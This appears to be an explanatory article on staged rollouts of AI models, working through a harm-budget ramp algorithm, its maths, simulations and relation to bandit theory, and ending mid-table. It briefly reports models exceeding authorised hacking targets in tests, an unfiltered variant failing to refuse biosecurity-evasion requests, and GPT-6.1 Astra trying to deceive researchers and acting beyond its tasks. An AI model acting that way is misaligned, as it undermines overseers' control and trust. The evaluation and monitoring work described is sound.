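# Staged Rollout of AI Models as a Sequential Experiment with a Harm Budget

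## How a new AI model reaches its users in stages

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new AI model to a limited group of users first, then widens access in steps. Software companies have long released new features this way, because a fault that reaches one user in a hundred does less damage than one that reaches everybody, and because the first users' experience helps the company decide whether to continue. AI developers now do the same with models that can write code, operate a computer and find security flaws. A larger step yields more information but exposes more people to the model's faults. In 2023, researchers at Harvard and LinkedIn published an algorithm that sets the size of each step from a harm budget, the total harm that a rollout may cause before it must stop. Whether such a budget suits AI models depends first on how developers widen access in practice and what they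 can learn while doing it.

### From finished model to general use

Before any customer sees the model, the developer runs offline tests, which give the model fixed sets of tasks and count the failures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes one such test, based on a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers give the model a hard or impossible hacking task and measure how often it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, did so in 48% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Offline tests are easy to repeat and put no customers at risk, but they cover only the situations that the testers thought of.

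A company can bring testing closer to real use by having its own staff use the model before release. OpenAI's employees had Astra for weeks before the launch, according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, a second OpenAI page of the same name, written for business customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, also describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

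Outside experts test the model at about the same time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, describes its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version to reach the public, in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early variant, running without the separate filters that normally surround the model, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix corrected a weakness in the model itself that those safeguards were already covering.

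Some customers and reviewers also get the model early. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*, names the design company Canva as one. Before the GPT-6.2 release, the reviewer Theo Browne sent OpenAI a feedback letter, which Willison (2026) quotes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Browne had asked the model to build a video game level, and after two hours it stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its sub-agents should write to. Reports like this reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for, but they don't show how common those faults are.

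The usual next step in software is a small A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to a small share of ordinary users, keeps the others on the old one, and compares the two. A small share can still be many people. OpenAI's products together had a billion active users in July 2026, according to eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and 1% of that is ten million. If the comparison looks acceptable, the developer raises the share, say from 1% to 5% to 20%, and compares again each time.

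The developer monitors the model throughout the rollout. For Astra, OpenAI described a system of classifiers, programs that sort a model's output into categories, which check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. As a last resort, the developer can roll back the release by returning users to the earlier model, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Rollback prevents further harm but cannot restore a deleted file or undo the leak of a password, so the number of people in the early steps matters even when the developer can reverse the release within hours.

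### What chance adds to a small test

Suppose that six people use a coding assistant, and that the harm in question is the number of files the assistant deletes without permission in a week. Three of the six are engineers, who work with backups and tight permissions. The other three are beginners. A developer with perfect knowledge could write down two numbers for each person, one for a week with the old model and one for the same week with the new:

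| User | Deletions with the old model | Deletions with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three engineers | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the three beginners | 2 | 3 |

Statisticians call these numbers potential outcomes. The effect of the new model on a person is the difference between that person's two numbers, which here is one extra deletion for everybody. In reality, each person spends the week with only one model, so nobody sees both numbers and the developer has to compare different people.

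So the developer gives the new model to three of the six, the treatment group, and keeps the other three, the control group, on the old one. One user's use of the new model for one stage, here a week, is one exposure, and this test involves three. Randomisation means that chance decides who goes where, for instance by drawing three names from a hat. There are 20 equally likely draws:

| Beginners in the treatment group | Number of draws | Treatment average minus control average |
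|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 9 | +1/3 |
| 2 | 9 | +5/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +3 |

Over all 20 draws, the difference averages exactly +1, the true effect. A single draw can differ from the true effect, and one of the 20 makes the new model look safer than the old one. But the developer knows how the draw works, so it can calculate how likely an error of a given size is. With thousands of users instead of six, a badly lopsided draw becomes very rare.

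The example takes for granted that one person's deletions do not depend on which model the others have. For some harms that is false.

### Four practices under one name

The phrase "staged release" entered AI in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. At the time, it meant publishing successively larger versions of a model, which is quite different from running an A/B test. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. In May it released the version with 355 million, along with a collection of texts from all four models so that other researchers could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. The 774-million version followed in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

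OpenAI was publishing GPT-2's weights, the files that make up the model. Anyone could download them and run the model unobserved, and OpenAI could not take them back or control who used the model or how many people did. It could choose only how strong a model to release and how long to wait before the next, and it used the nine months to look for problems with the weaker versions before releasing the strongest.

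Most leading models now run on the developer's own machines, and customers use them through an app or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The developer can therefore decide who gets access, what they may do with the model, and when to withdraw access. The term "staged release" has broadened as a result. It now means little more than starting with limited access and using that period to find and fix problems, and it covers at least four practices.

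When a developer releases weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, each stage involves a different model. Results from one stage then apply to the next only as far as the smaller model resembles the larger one, and the smaller model may lack the abilities that worry people most.

A *randomised ramp* gives the same model to a randomly chosen share of users and increases that share over time. It repeats the A/B test of the six users with larger and larger groups.

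*Selected access* also starts with few users, but the developer chooses them based on how much it trusts them, what they want the model for, or what they pay.

A developer can also give everybody the model and switch on some of its features later. OpenAI did this in part with Astra, which at launch would review code for security flaws but refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI planned to relax such restrictions in the following weeks through Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work. The absence of harm in the first weeks is little evidence that a feature switched on later is safe.

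### Who got the new models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

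In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the arrangement works as licensing in practice, and notes that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. 9to5Mac described the same pattern when GPT-6 Astra came out.

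GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers on 3 September. OpenAI described them on its launch page only as "a limited set of organizations", but Axios identified them as members of the Daybreak programme in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 a month Pro plans got access a day later. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan also got the model, but could not use it in the ordinary chat window, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. For Enterprise customers, the model was off until their administrators turned it on. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access.

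OpenAI was cautious mainly because of the risk of hacking. Astra was the first model it placed at the "critical" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. According to Axios, a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. Hacking was also its reason for releasing the model at all. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that society needed tools like Astra to defend itself against a coming change in cyberattacks, eNCA reported. That argument is also a reason to give defenders access first.

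OpenAI announced the wider release on the same day as the narrow one, saying it would follow "over the coming days". Its availability notice named no result required from the first group before the second could start, and releasing to a smaller group first does not by itself make that step an experiment. The company may well have had internal conditions for going on, but it did not publish them in the notice.

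OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled it in late September, before the first stage of a rollout. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relayed press reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Specialists who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision and wanted to know more about it. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, said that such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. A rollout would have measured some of that likelihood by exposing users to possible harm, and there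 is little case for doing that when offline tests already show a model deceiving its testers.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November with a much wider first stage. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported same-day access for Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and for developers through the API. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Enterprise and Edu workspaces still had both models off by default, the ordinary chat window kept its existing models, and OpenAI's release notes used the word "preview" without defining what it changed. Both models were at the same critical cybersecurity level as GPT-6 Astra, which had started with a few organisations. One plausible reason for the wider release is that paying customers had already had access to a model of that class for over two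 months, so releasing another added less risk. Rojas also mentions tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests about hacking.

### Which releases allow a fair comparison

If the developer gives the new model to the three engineers among the same six users because it trusts them, the treatment group averages one deletion and the control group two. The new model appears to prevent one deletion per user, when it actually adds one for every user. This split is the most misleading of the 20 possible random draws, and selecting the engineers produces it every time. Adding more users doesn't correct the error, since three million engineers and three million beginners would give a more precise estimate that is just as wrong.

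The error can go in either direction. Members of a cybersecurity programme may be better than most users at catching a model's mistakes, which would make it look safer than it is. They also work mainly on hacking tasks, where Astra's abilities are most dangerous, and that could make it look more dangerous than it is. Deliberate misuse is even harder to judge from such a group, because the developer chose its members partly for being unlikely to attempt it. An analyst can adjust only for differences that the developer has recorded, such as profession or type of task.

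Claude Mythos Preview and the first day of GPT-6 Astra were both selected access by purpose. GPT-6 Astra's next steps were selected access by subscription, with the advanced hacking features held back for later. Pre-release access for the government is expert testing by one selected body. GPT-6.1 Astra had no rollout to classify. GPT-6.2 was again selected access by subscription, but workspace owners also decided whether to enable it, and Plus and Pro users picked it from a menu. People who pick the newest model for a job probably differ from those who don't, as do the jobs they use it for.

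OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used any randomization in deciding who got Astra or GPT-6.2 first, how many people each step reached, or what it compared them with. OpenAI could have randomized access without changing the eligibility rules. It could have chosen the Daybreak members by purpose, as it did, and then drawn lots for which of them got Astra one week and which the next. Only the offer needs to be random, because comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone still waiting stays fair even if some never open the model, although those who don't open it dilute the measured effect. The result would hold for Daybreak members, but OpenAI would have to draw lots again for Plus subscribers.

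## An algorithm that sets each stage from the harm budget left

A developer that randomly assigns users to a new model still has to decide how many get it at each stage. LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, long left that choice to the people running each one. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) found that staff had used over 300 different sequences of rollout percentages in 2015 alone. Staff also kept experiments at 5% of users for about as long as at 50%, although the small stages are meant to catch damage and the 50% stage to measure the effect.

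*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces this judgement with a calculation. The developer sets a harm budget and a ruin tolerance before the rollout. Before each stage, the algorithm calculates how large the stage can be without making ruin too likely. The May 2023 preprint and the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, contain the same model, theorem, algorithm and simulations. The conference version, whose printed title begins *Balance Risk and Reward*, adds a short passage explicitly stating that the aim is to treat as many users as possible over the whole ramp without exceeding the budget.

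### What counts against the budget

The method needs a numerical outcome for each user at each stage, with higher numbers being better. The total effect of a stage, r_t, is the sum over its treated users of the new-version outcome minus the old-version outcome. Users in the control group add nothing to r_t. R_t is the running total after stage t, and a negative total means harm. For the file deletions of the six users, a developer would record each deletion as −1. Every user then has an effect of −1, and a stage that treats three of them has a total effect of −3.

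The budget B is also negative, say −500. If the ramp has T stages, the requirement is

P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the probability that the total ends at −500 or lower must be at most 5%. This requirement applies only to the final total, so a rollout that fell to −520 in its fourth stage and climbed back to −300 by its tenth would count as a success.

The developer has to estimate how much of the harm budget it has used, because it never sees what the treated users' outcomes would have been with the old version. It estimates those outcomes from the control group, and the next stage has to be small enough to allow for the resulting error in the estimate of past harm.

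Li and colleagues also assume that everyone who receives the new version uses it, and that nobody's outcome depends on which version other people have.

### Dividing the ruin tolerance among the stages

A developer wants to use what it learns during the rollout, so it cannot plan all ten stages in advance. Li and colleagues therefore break the requirement for the whole rollout into a separate requirement for each stage.

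The total can be at or below B after stage t for two reasons. Either it was already there after the previous stage, or it was above B and stage t pushed it down. Hence

P(R_t ≤ B) ≤ P(R_{t−1} ≤ B) + P(R_{t−1} > B and R_t ≤ B).

The sign is "≤" because some rollouts that were already below B recover during stage t, and the right-hand side counts them as ruined anyway. Now suppose the developer always picks a stage size for which the chance of ruin in that stage, given the data so far and no ruin before, is at most Δ_t. Then the last term is at most Δ_t · P(R_{t−1} > B). Writing each probability of ruin as one minus the probability of no ruin gives

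P(R_t > B) ≥ (1 − Δ_t) · P(R_{t−1} > B).

Each stage t multiplies the probability of having avoided ruin by at least 1 − Δ_t. Before the first stage that probability is 1, so after T stages it is at least (1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2)…(1 − Δ_T). The developer meets the overall requirement if this product is at least 1 − δ.

For ten equal stages and a tolerance of 5%, Δ is 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.0051. Li and colleagues present this split as less wasteful than the usual method of adding up the stage probabilities, which would allow 0.0050 per stage, but at this tolerance the gain is only about 0.0001 per stage.

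The stages need not carry equal risk, and the developer doesn't have to know in advance how many there will be. When the number is unknown, Li and colleagues offer a sequence in which Δ_t shrinks with the square of the stage number. With δ = 0.05, Δ_t is about 3.1% at the first stage, 0.8% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. The developer therefore accepts most of the risk at the first stage, when it knows least about the model.

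A developer can also hold back some of the budget itself by giving a stage a stricter limit, b_t, than B. With B = −500, it might set b_t = −400 for the first five stages, allowing losses of only 400 in that period. Both versions of the paper misprint the condition for a reserve as b_t < B, but the theorem requires b_t ≥ B. Anyone who programs the algorithm from the paper will also need to correct the upper limit on Δ_t, which is negative in the first stage as printed. The correct limit is 1 − (1 − δ) / ∏_{i<t}(1 − Δ_i).

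### From observed outcomes to the size of a stage

The theorem holds for any kind of outcome, but it does not tell the developer how to calculate the chance of ruin. For that, Li and colleagues assume that outcomes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around one unknown average for the old version and another for the new. The developer starts with a prior for each average, also normal, with a mean p and a variance g. A large g means that the developer knows little. Suppose n users then produce outcomes that add up to S, and individual outcomes vary around their average with variance s². The posterior for the average is again normal, with

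posterior variance = 1 / (1/g + n/s²),

posterior mean = posterior variance · (p/g + S/s²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed mean, and the observed mean gets more weight as n grows. A developer that doesn't know s² can estimate it from earlier stages or from a small trial before the first stage.

Call the posterior mean and variance a and u for the new version, and c and v for the old. Suppose that M users have already had the new version, that their outcomes add up to S, and that the developer is considering m users for the next stage. The total after that stage will consist of

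- S, which the developer knows;
- plus the outcomes of the m new users, which it will see later;
- minus what all M + m treated users would have scored with the old version, which it will never see.

The expected total is therefore S + ma − (M + m)c, and its variance is

m²u + ms² + (M + m)²v + (M + m)s².

The terms with u and v reflect errors in the estimated averages. Such an error applies to every user, so its contribution grows with the square of the group's size. The terms with s² reflect differences between individuals, which partly cancel out, so their contribution grows only in proportion to the group's size. The last two terms remain even when m is zero, because the developer is still unsure how much harm resulted from giving the model to the first M users.

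The stage is small enough if the expected total, minus z standard deviations, stays above the limit b. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) Here z is the number of standard deviations below the mean at which a normal distribution leaves a probability of Δ_t, and for Δ_t = 0.0051 it is 2.57. Let G = S − cM − b, the estimated budget left. The condition is then

G + m(a − c) ≥ z · standard deviation.

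Squaring both sides and treating them as equal turns this into a quadratic equation, αm² + βm + γ = 0, with

α = z²(u + v) − (a − c)²,

β = z²(2s² + 2vM) − 2G(a − c),

γ = z²(vM² + s²M) − G².

The algorithm first checks whether treating half of the stage's users would satisfy the condition, and if so it treats half. Otherwise it solves the equation and rounds the solutions down. Squaring can create false solutions, so it tests each rounded solution against the original condition and keeps the largest that passes. If none passes, it treats nobody.

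The theorem requires the chance of ruin given that ruin has not happened yet, but this calculation omits that condition. Li and colleagues prove that, in the normal model, the omission can only make the estimated risk too high. It also simplifies the calculation, because the developer needs only sums and variances from earlier stages and never has to simulate rare disasters.

### A worked ramp

Take the settings that Li and colleagues use in their simulations: ten stages of 500 users each, prior means of 0, prior variances of 100 and outcome variances of 10. Let the budget be −500 and the ruin tolerance 5%. Before the first stage there are no data, so M and S are zero, the expected effect is zero and the whole budget of 500 is left. The condition becomes

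500 ≥ 2.57 · √(200m² + 20m),

which holds up to m = 13.7, so 13 people get the new version. At 13, the margin of 2.57 standard deviations comes to 474 points, and at 14 it would be 510. Over 99% of the variance comes from the 200m² term, which reflects the developer's ignorance of the two averages. Differences between individual users hardly matter yet.

Suppose the 487 control users average 5 points and the 13 treated users average 3. The treated users scored 39 points in total, and the control group suggests that they would have scored about 65 with the old version. The estimated harm is therefore 26 points, which leaves 474 in the budget. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 12 points, nearly all of it because nobody observed how those 13 users would have scored with the old version.

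The second stage can have 103 treated users. At that size, the algorithm expects to lose another 208 points, and the margin takes 264 more, for a total of 472. One more user would push the total past 474. Other results from the first 13 users would have led to other sizes:

| Average of the 13 treated users (control group: 5) | Estimated effect per user | Users treated in stage two |
|---|---|---|
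| 6 | +1 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 203 |
| 4 | −1 | 138 |
| 3 | −2 | 103 |
| 0 | −5 | 55 |

In the last three rows, the new version looks worse than the old one, yet the next stage is several times larger than the first. The results from the 13 users have removed most of the uncertainty that kept the first stage small, and the losses the developer now expects fit within the budget. The formula doesn't account for whether the new version is worth having, so a developer that wants to withdraw a version once it is clearly harmful has to add a rule for that.

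If every later stage produces the same averages of 3 and 5, the third stage has 62 treated users, the fourth 10 and the fifth 2. After four stages, 188 people have had the new version, with an estimated total harm of 376. That leaves 124 points, and the algorithm needs nearly all of them as a margin because the uncertainty about past harm alone takes up 117.

The fall from 103 users to 62 raises a practical difficulty. Li and colleagues model each stage as a separate group of users. But *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) reports that most technology companies keep people on the new version once they have it, so that their experience stays consistent. If the 103 users keep the new version during stage three, they add 103 exposures to a stage limited to 62. The developer must then either exceed the limit or return some of them to the old model while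 the rollout is still under way.

### How the algorithm performed

Li and colleagues first simulated the ramps, running each case 500 times. In one case the new version was better than the old by one point per user, and in another it was worse by one point. In a third, its average started at −2 and improved by half a point per stage up to +2. Larger budgets and tolerances generally gave faster ramps. In the improving case, a small budget with a low tolerance could keep the ramp from reaching half the users, because losses in the early stages left too little budget for the good later ones.

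Saving some of the budget or tolerance for later stages led to a faster ramp once the new version had improved. One setting capped losses at 400 of the 500 points for the first five stages. Another gave each of those stages a tolerance of only 0.01% and each later stage 0.19%.

New versions do improve between stages. Mao and Bojinov describe a LinkedIn team testing a new automatic bidding strategy for advertisers. In the first stage, the strategy improved the main metrics, but campaigns aimed at small audiences no longer spent their budgets. The team made one setting adapt to each campaign and confirmed in later stages that this fixed the problem. Mao and Bojinov estimate that, over seven months of experiments, changes made between stages brought an additional 20% improvement in one of LinkedIn's primary metrics.

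To find out how often the budget ran out, Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated rollouts for each of five kinds of outcome, with a budget of −500 and a tolerance of 5%:

| Simulated outcomes | Rollouts ending in ruin |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.22% |
| Normal, with each user's two outcomes strongly correlated | 1.52% |
| Only two possible values, 0 and 6.4 | 1.30% |
| Fat-tailed, with more extreme values than the normal | 1.24% |
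| Normal, with the new version getting worse by one point every stage | 18.28% |

The effect of +1 in the first four rows, which appears in both versions of the paper, must be a sign error. The formulas for the two-valued and fat-tailed outcomes produce an effect of −1, and a model that helped each user by one point would almost never exhaust the budget.

In those four rows, ruin was about a quarter as common as the tolerance allowed. This is probably because, as in the worked ramp, the stages for a harmful version shrink to almost nothing after the first few, so most of the tolerance set aside for later stages goes unused. A less cautious rule could have treated more people within the same 5% tolerance.

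The four results are similar, as one would expect from the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent outcomes is close to normal even when the individual outcomes are not, as long as no single one dominates the sum. That last condition matters for AI, where a harm that affects one user in a million could exceed the whole budget. None of the simulations included such a harm. The two-valued outcomes took their higher value in 58% of cases with the old version and 42% with the new, so both values were common.

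The method failed when the effect kept worsening. The posterior mean gives users from the first stage the same weight as users from the latest one, so the estimate lags behind the current effect. Each new stage then does more harm than estimated. Li and colleagues predicted this failure. Their proof for outcomes that are not normally distributed requires a prior that isn't too optimistic, variance estimates that aren't too low, and an effect that stays about the same or improves.

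An AI rollout could easily violate the last condition. Harm per user may rise if the rollout unlocks riskier features as it goes, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6 Astra. The users and their tasks can change too. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on models whose data shift over time, points out that the comparison period in a staged release is itself part of the shift, and that there is little formal work on the problem.

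The most realistic test used a six-stage release at LinkedIn. Because privacy rules prevented access to individual records, Li and colleagues simulated users from the average and variance of each stage, with the population scaled down by a factor of 10,000 to roughly 7,600 to 10,800 per stage. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their rollout percentages without an explicit budget. Their schedule roughly matched the algorithm's when the budget was −1,500, the tolerance was 1% and losses in the early stages could not exceed 400. Li and colleagues suggest that one could infer the budget and tolerance implied by any past rollout in the same way.

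The budget, the tolerance and the early limit can all vary, so several combinations may fit the same schedule, and an outsider may not be able to infer from it how much risk a company has accepted. The case also provides little evidence about protection from harm, because the new feature did no harm on average. Its measured effects ranged from 0 to +0.0011 per user, and treating half the scaled-down population in all six stages would have produced a gain of about 18 points.

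### The guarantee stops at half the users

The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half of a stage's users, because an even split makes the comparison most precise. If a share q of the users gets the new version, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at q = ½ and 2.8 times as large at q = 10%. LinkedIn calls the even split the maximum power ramp. Xu and colleagues write that once an experiment has passed this point, "there should be no additional concerns regarding end user impact". Any further steps only check whether the servers can handle the traffic.

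The 5% tolerance therefore covers only the ramp-up to half the users. Suppose a new version causes a loss of a tenth of a point per user per stage. Ten stages with 250 treated users each would use up 250 points, half of the budget. After a full launch to all 500 users, the loss would be 50 points per stage, and the rest of the budget would be gone in five more stages. With every user on the new version, there would be no control group left for estimating the loss.

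That may be acceptable for a change to a website, because the company has measured the average effect as precisely as it can and decides separately whether to launch. An AI developer can't rely on the same reasoning for harms too rare to show up in that average. The theorem holds for groups of any size, so the developer could raise the cap and use larger stages as long as it kept some users on the old model. Xu and colleagues describe such an arrangement, called a holdout, in which around 5% of users stay on the old version for a month or more. They recommend it for learning about long-term effects, but it could also let the developer keep applying a harm budget after the launch.

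### Gains to some users pay for losses to others

The algorithm adds up the gains and losses of everyone in a stage, so the total can hide serious harm. Suppose that 100 people get the new model, 99 of them gain 5 points each and one loses 400. The net gain is 95 points, so the budget left is larger than it was before the stage. The budget also grows in the first row of the worked example, where 13 users each do a point better than the control group and the estimated budget left rises from 500 to 513.

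Letting gains offset losses is right for a metric like advertising revenue, since the company cares only about the total. It is much less obvious that faster answers for 99 people should make up for one person's deleted files, and a developer that rejects that trade needs to record losses without subtracting gains.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, rejects a related kind of offset, in which possible gains cancel possible losses. It deals with changes that should not affect users' experience, such as moving to new software infrastructure, and calculates the expected loss from launching them by counting any possible gain as zero. If the estimated effect is zero with a standard error of 1%, averaging gains and losses gives zero, but this measure gives an expected loss of 0.4%. Doubling the standard error doubles the expected loss to 0.8%.

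They compared the measure with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments. A limit of 1% reproduced all 17 decisions. When they set the limit without using the experiment they were predicting, it matched all 14 approvals but only two of the three rejections, and three rejections are too few to support a firm conclusion. The measure also uses the average effect across users. It stops a possible good result from cancelling a possible bad one, but the average can still hide the one person who lost 400 points among 99 who were satisfied.

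Li and colleagues extend their method to let the developer choose any formula that turns a user's outcomes into a harm score. One such formula takes the worst effect across several metrics, so that faster answers no longer make up for the same user's lost files. The sum of these scores may not be normally distributed, so the extension uses Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a known mean and variance. Under this inequality, the probability of falling at least k standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²).

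Covering every possible distribution makes the rule very cautious. k has to be 13.9 instead of 2.57 to bring the probability down to 0.0051. In the first stage of the worked example, 2 people would get the new version instead of 13. Unlike the simpler algorithm, the extension also needs computer simulation to estimate the means and variances. Li and colleagues say their preliminary tests were satisfactory but give no figures.

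### The probability depends on the prior

Before the first stage there is no data, so the algorithm relies on the prior for its estimates. In the example, each average had a prior variance of 100. If the developer had been more confident and set it to 10, the first stage would have had 43 treated users, and with a variance of 1 it would have had 132. For the same product, a developer in a hurry could therefore make the first stage ten times larger by lowering the prior variance, without changing the budget or the tolerance, which are supposed to limit the risk.

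The 5% is an average over all the products that the prior describes, good and bad, because the proof for the normal model assumes that the true averages come from the prior. For a single product, the risk can be far higher. If a new version's true effect is a loss of 40 points per user, the first 13 users lose about 520 points in total, and the rollout is ruined in its first stage about nine times out of ten. The guarantee still holds on average because the prior gives an effect that bad a probability of only about 0.2%.

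*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) similarly argues that what a Bayesian test guarantees depends on the prior and stopping rule the company chooses. One choice gives the same numbers as an ordinary significance test. Others limit false alarms under continuous monitoring, or minimise the expected loss from a launch decision.

Alcain and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from a company's own record of past launches, so that teams cannot choose a convenient one. But they note that with an informative prior, the rule blocks a harmful launch only when the data contain much stronger signs of harm. LinkedIn runs thousands of experiments a year, so it has a record from which to estimate such a prior. An AI developer has released far fewer flagship models, and it is most careful with a new model that can do things no earlier one could.

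## Whether the method is really a bandit

Both versions of the paper call the staged rollout a "constrained batched bandit problem", and Li and colleagues added "Batched-Bandit Strategy" to the title for the conference. A reader who knows the term will expect a method that finds out which model is better and moves users to it, with a proof that little is lost while finding out. The theorem behind the ramp algorithm instead concerns the probability of ruin.

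### Arms, rewards and regret

"Bandit" is short for one-armed bandit, an old name for a slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several machines with unknown payouts, and on each turn learns the payout only of the machine they play. Researchers call each option an arm, whether it is a machine, a drug or an AI model, and call the payout a reward. The gambler has to try each machine often enough to find the best one, which is called exploration. But each turn spent on a worse machine is a turn not spent playing the best one, which is called exploitation.

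Regret is the expected reward a gambler loses by exploring instead of always choosing the best arm. With two arms, it equals the gap between their average rewards times the number of turns spent on the worse one. Suppose one support assistant solves 80% of users' problems and another solves 70%. If a company splits 10,000 users evenly between them, its regret is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 problems that the better assistant would have solved. If it keeps splitting evenly, the regret doubles when the number of users doubles. A bandit algorithm's regret should grow more slowly than the number of users, for instance with the square root, so that the regret per user shrinks towards zero.

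In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and learn from each group only once its results are in. They divide T patients into M batches, and each patient's treatment may depend only on results from earlier batches. In the policies they study, the experimenter splits each batch evenly between treatments until a statistical test favours one, then gives that treatment to all remaining patients. If the test hasn't favoured one by the last batch, everybody in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average so far, because there are no later patients who could benefit from the results of an even split.

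Regret falls quickly with the first few batches. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret of their best policy with T patients and M batches grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million patients, that is about 10,000 with two batches, 2,700 with three and 1,600 with four, against 1,000 for an experimenter who can adjust after every patient. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends such results from two arms to any number. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, Jiang and Ma (2025) found that when the best option differs from user to user, an experimenter who doesn't know how hard the options are to tell apart incurs a regret penalty that grows with the number of users. The penalty nearly disappears once the number of batches is on the order of log log T, which is about 3 for a billion users, ignoring constants.

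### How far the ramp algorithm fits

The ramp algorithm has two arms, the old model and the new one, and uses earlier results to set each stage, so it meets Perchet and colleagues' definition of a batched policy. But a fixed schedule of 5%, 20% and 50% also meets that definition, because a policy can ignore the data. Meeting the definition is therefore weak evidence that the method is a bandit.

The method differs from a bandit in its objective. Li and colleagues maximise the number of treated users over the whole ramp, subject to the limit on ruin, and users' outcomes matter only through that limit. A model that is a point worse per user therefore counts for as much as one that is a point better, as long as the harm stays within the budget. This is why the worked ramp could grow from 13 users to 103 after a bad first stage, whereas a bandit algorithm would have moved people back to the old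 version.

"Staged Rollout of AI Models as a Sequential Experiment with a Harm Budget" proves no bound on regret, and its algorithm as it stands could not have a good one, because it never gives the new version to more than half of the users. If the new version is better by one point per user and each stage has 500 users, the algorithm forgoes at least 250 points at every stage. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, as it did for the company that kept splitting evenly. The loss stops only with a full launch, which the developer decides on separately.

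If the new version is harmful, its regret relative to the old model is the expected harm to the treated users, so the harm budget limits that regret. The budget does not limit regret relative to the best model, which is the kind that bandit theory is mostly about.

The algorithm also puts no value on what would be learned from a larger stage. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, Ceylan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does value such learning, for services such as Netflix that recommend newly released items. The service must decide what share of each day's users should get a random item instead of the one that currently looks best. A larger share lowers today's reward but makes tomorrow's estimates more accurate, which raises the expected reward of the items chosen from them. The method calculates both effects for every remaining day and picks the shares with the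 lowest expected regret.

The ramp algorithm chooses the largest stage it can, which yields about as much information as the ruin limit allows, but it does not weigh the value of that information against the harm.

The problem justifies the name "bandit" better than the algorithm does. To treat as many people as possible over ten stages, a developer would have to plan ahead, sometimes accepting a smaller stage now to save budget for later. Bandit research studies this kind of trade-off between learning and spending. Li and colleagues avoid it by solving "a relaxed version" of the problem, in which each stage is as large as it can be regardless of later stages. Their own simulations with a reserved budget showed that this can be a mistake.

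### Which limit is closest to a harm budget

Several lines of research add a limit to the basic bandit problem. In the table, X_s is the reward from exposure s, t is the number of exposures so far, and μ_old is the old model's average reward. All the budgets are positive except the ramp algorithm's B.

| Problem | Formal limit | Aim |
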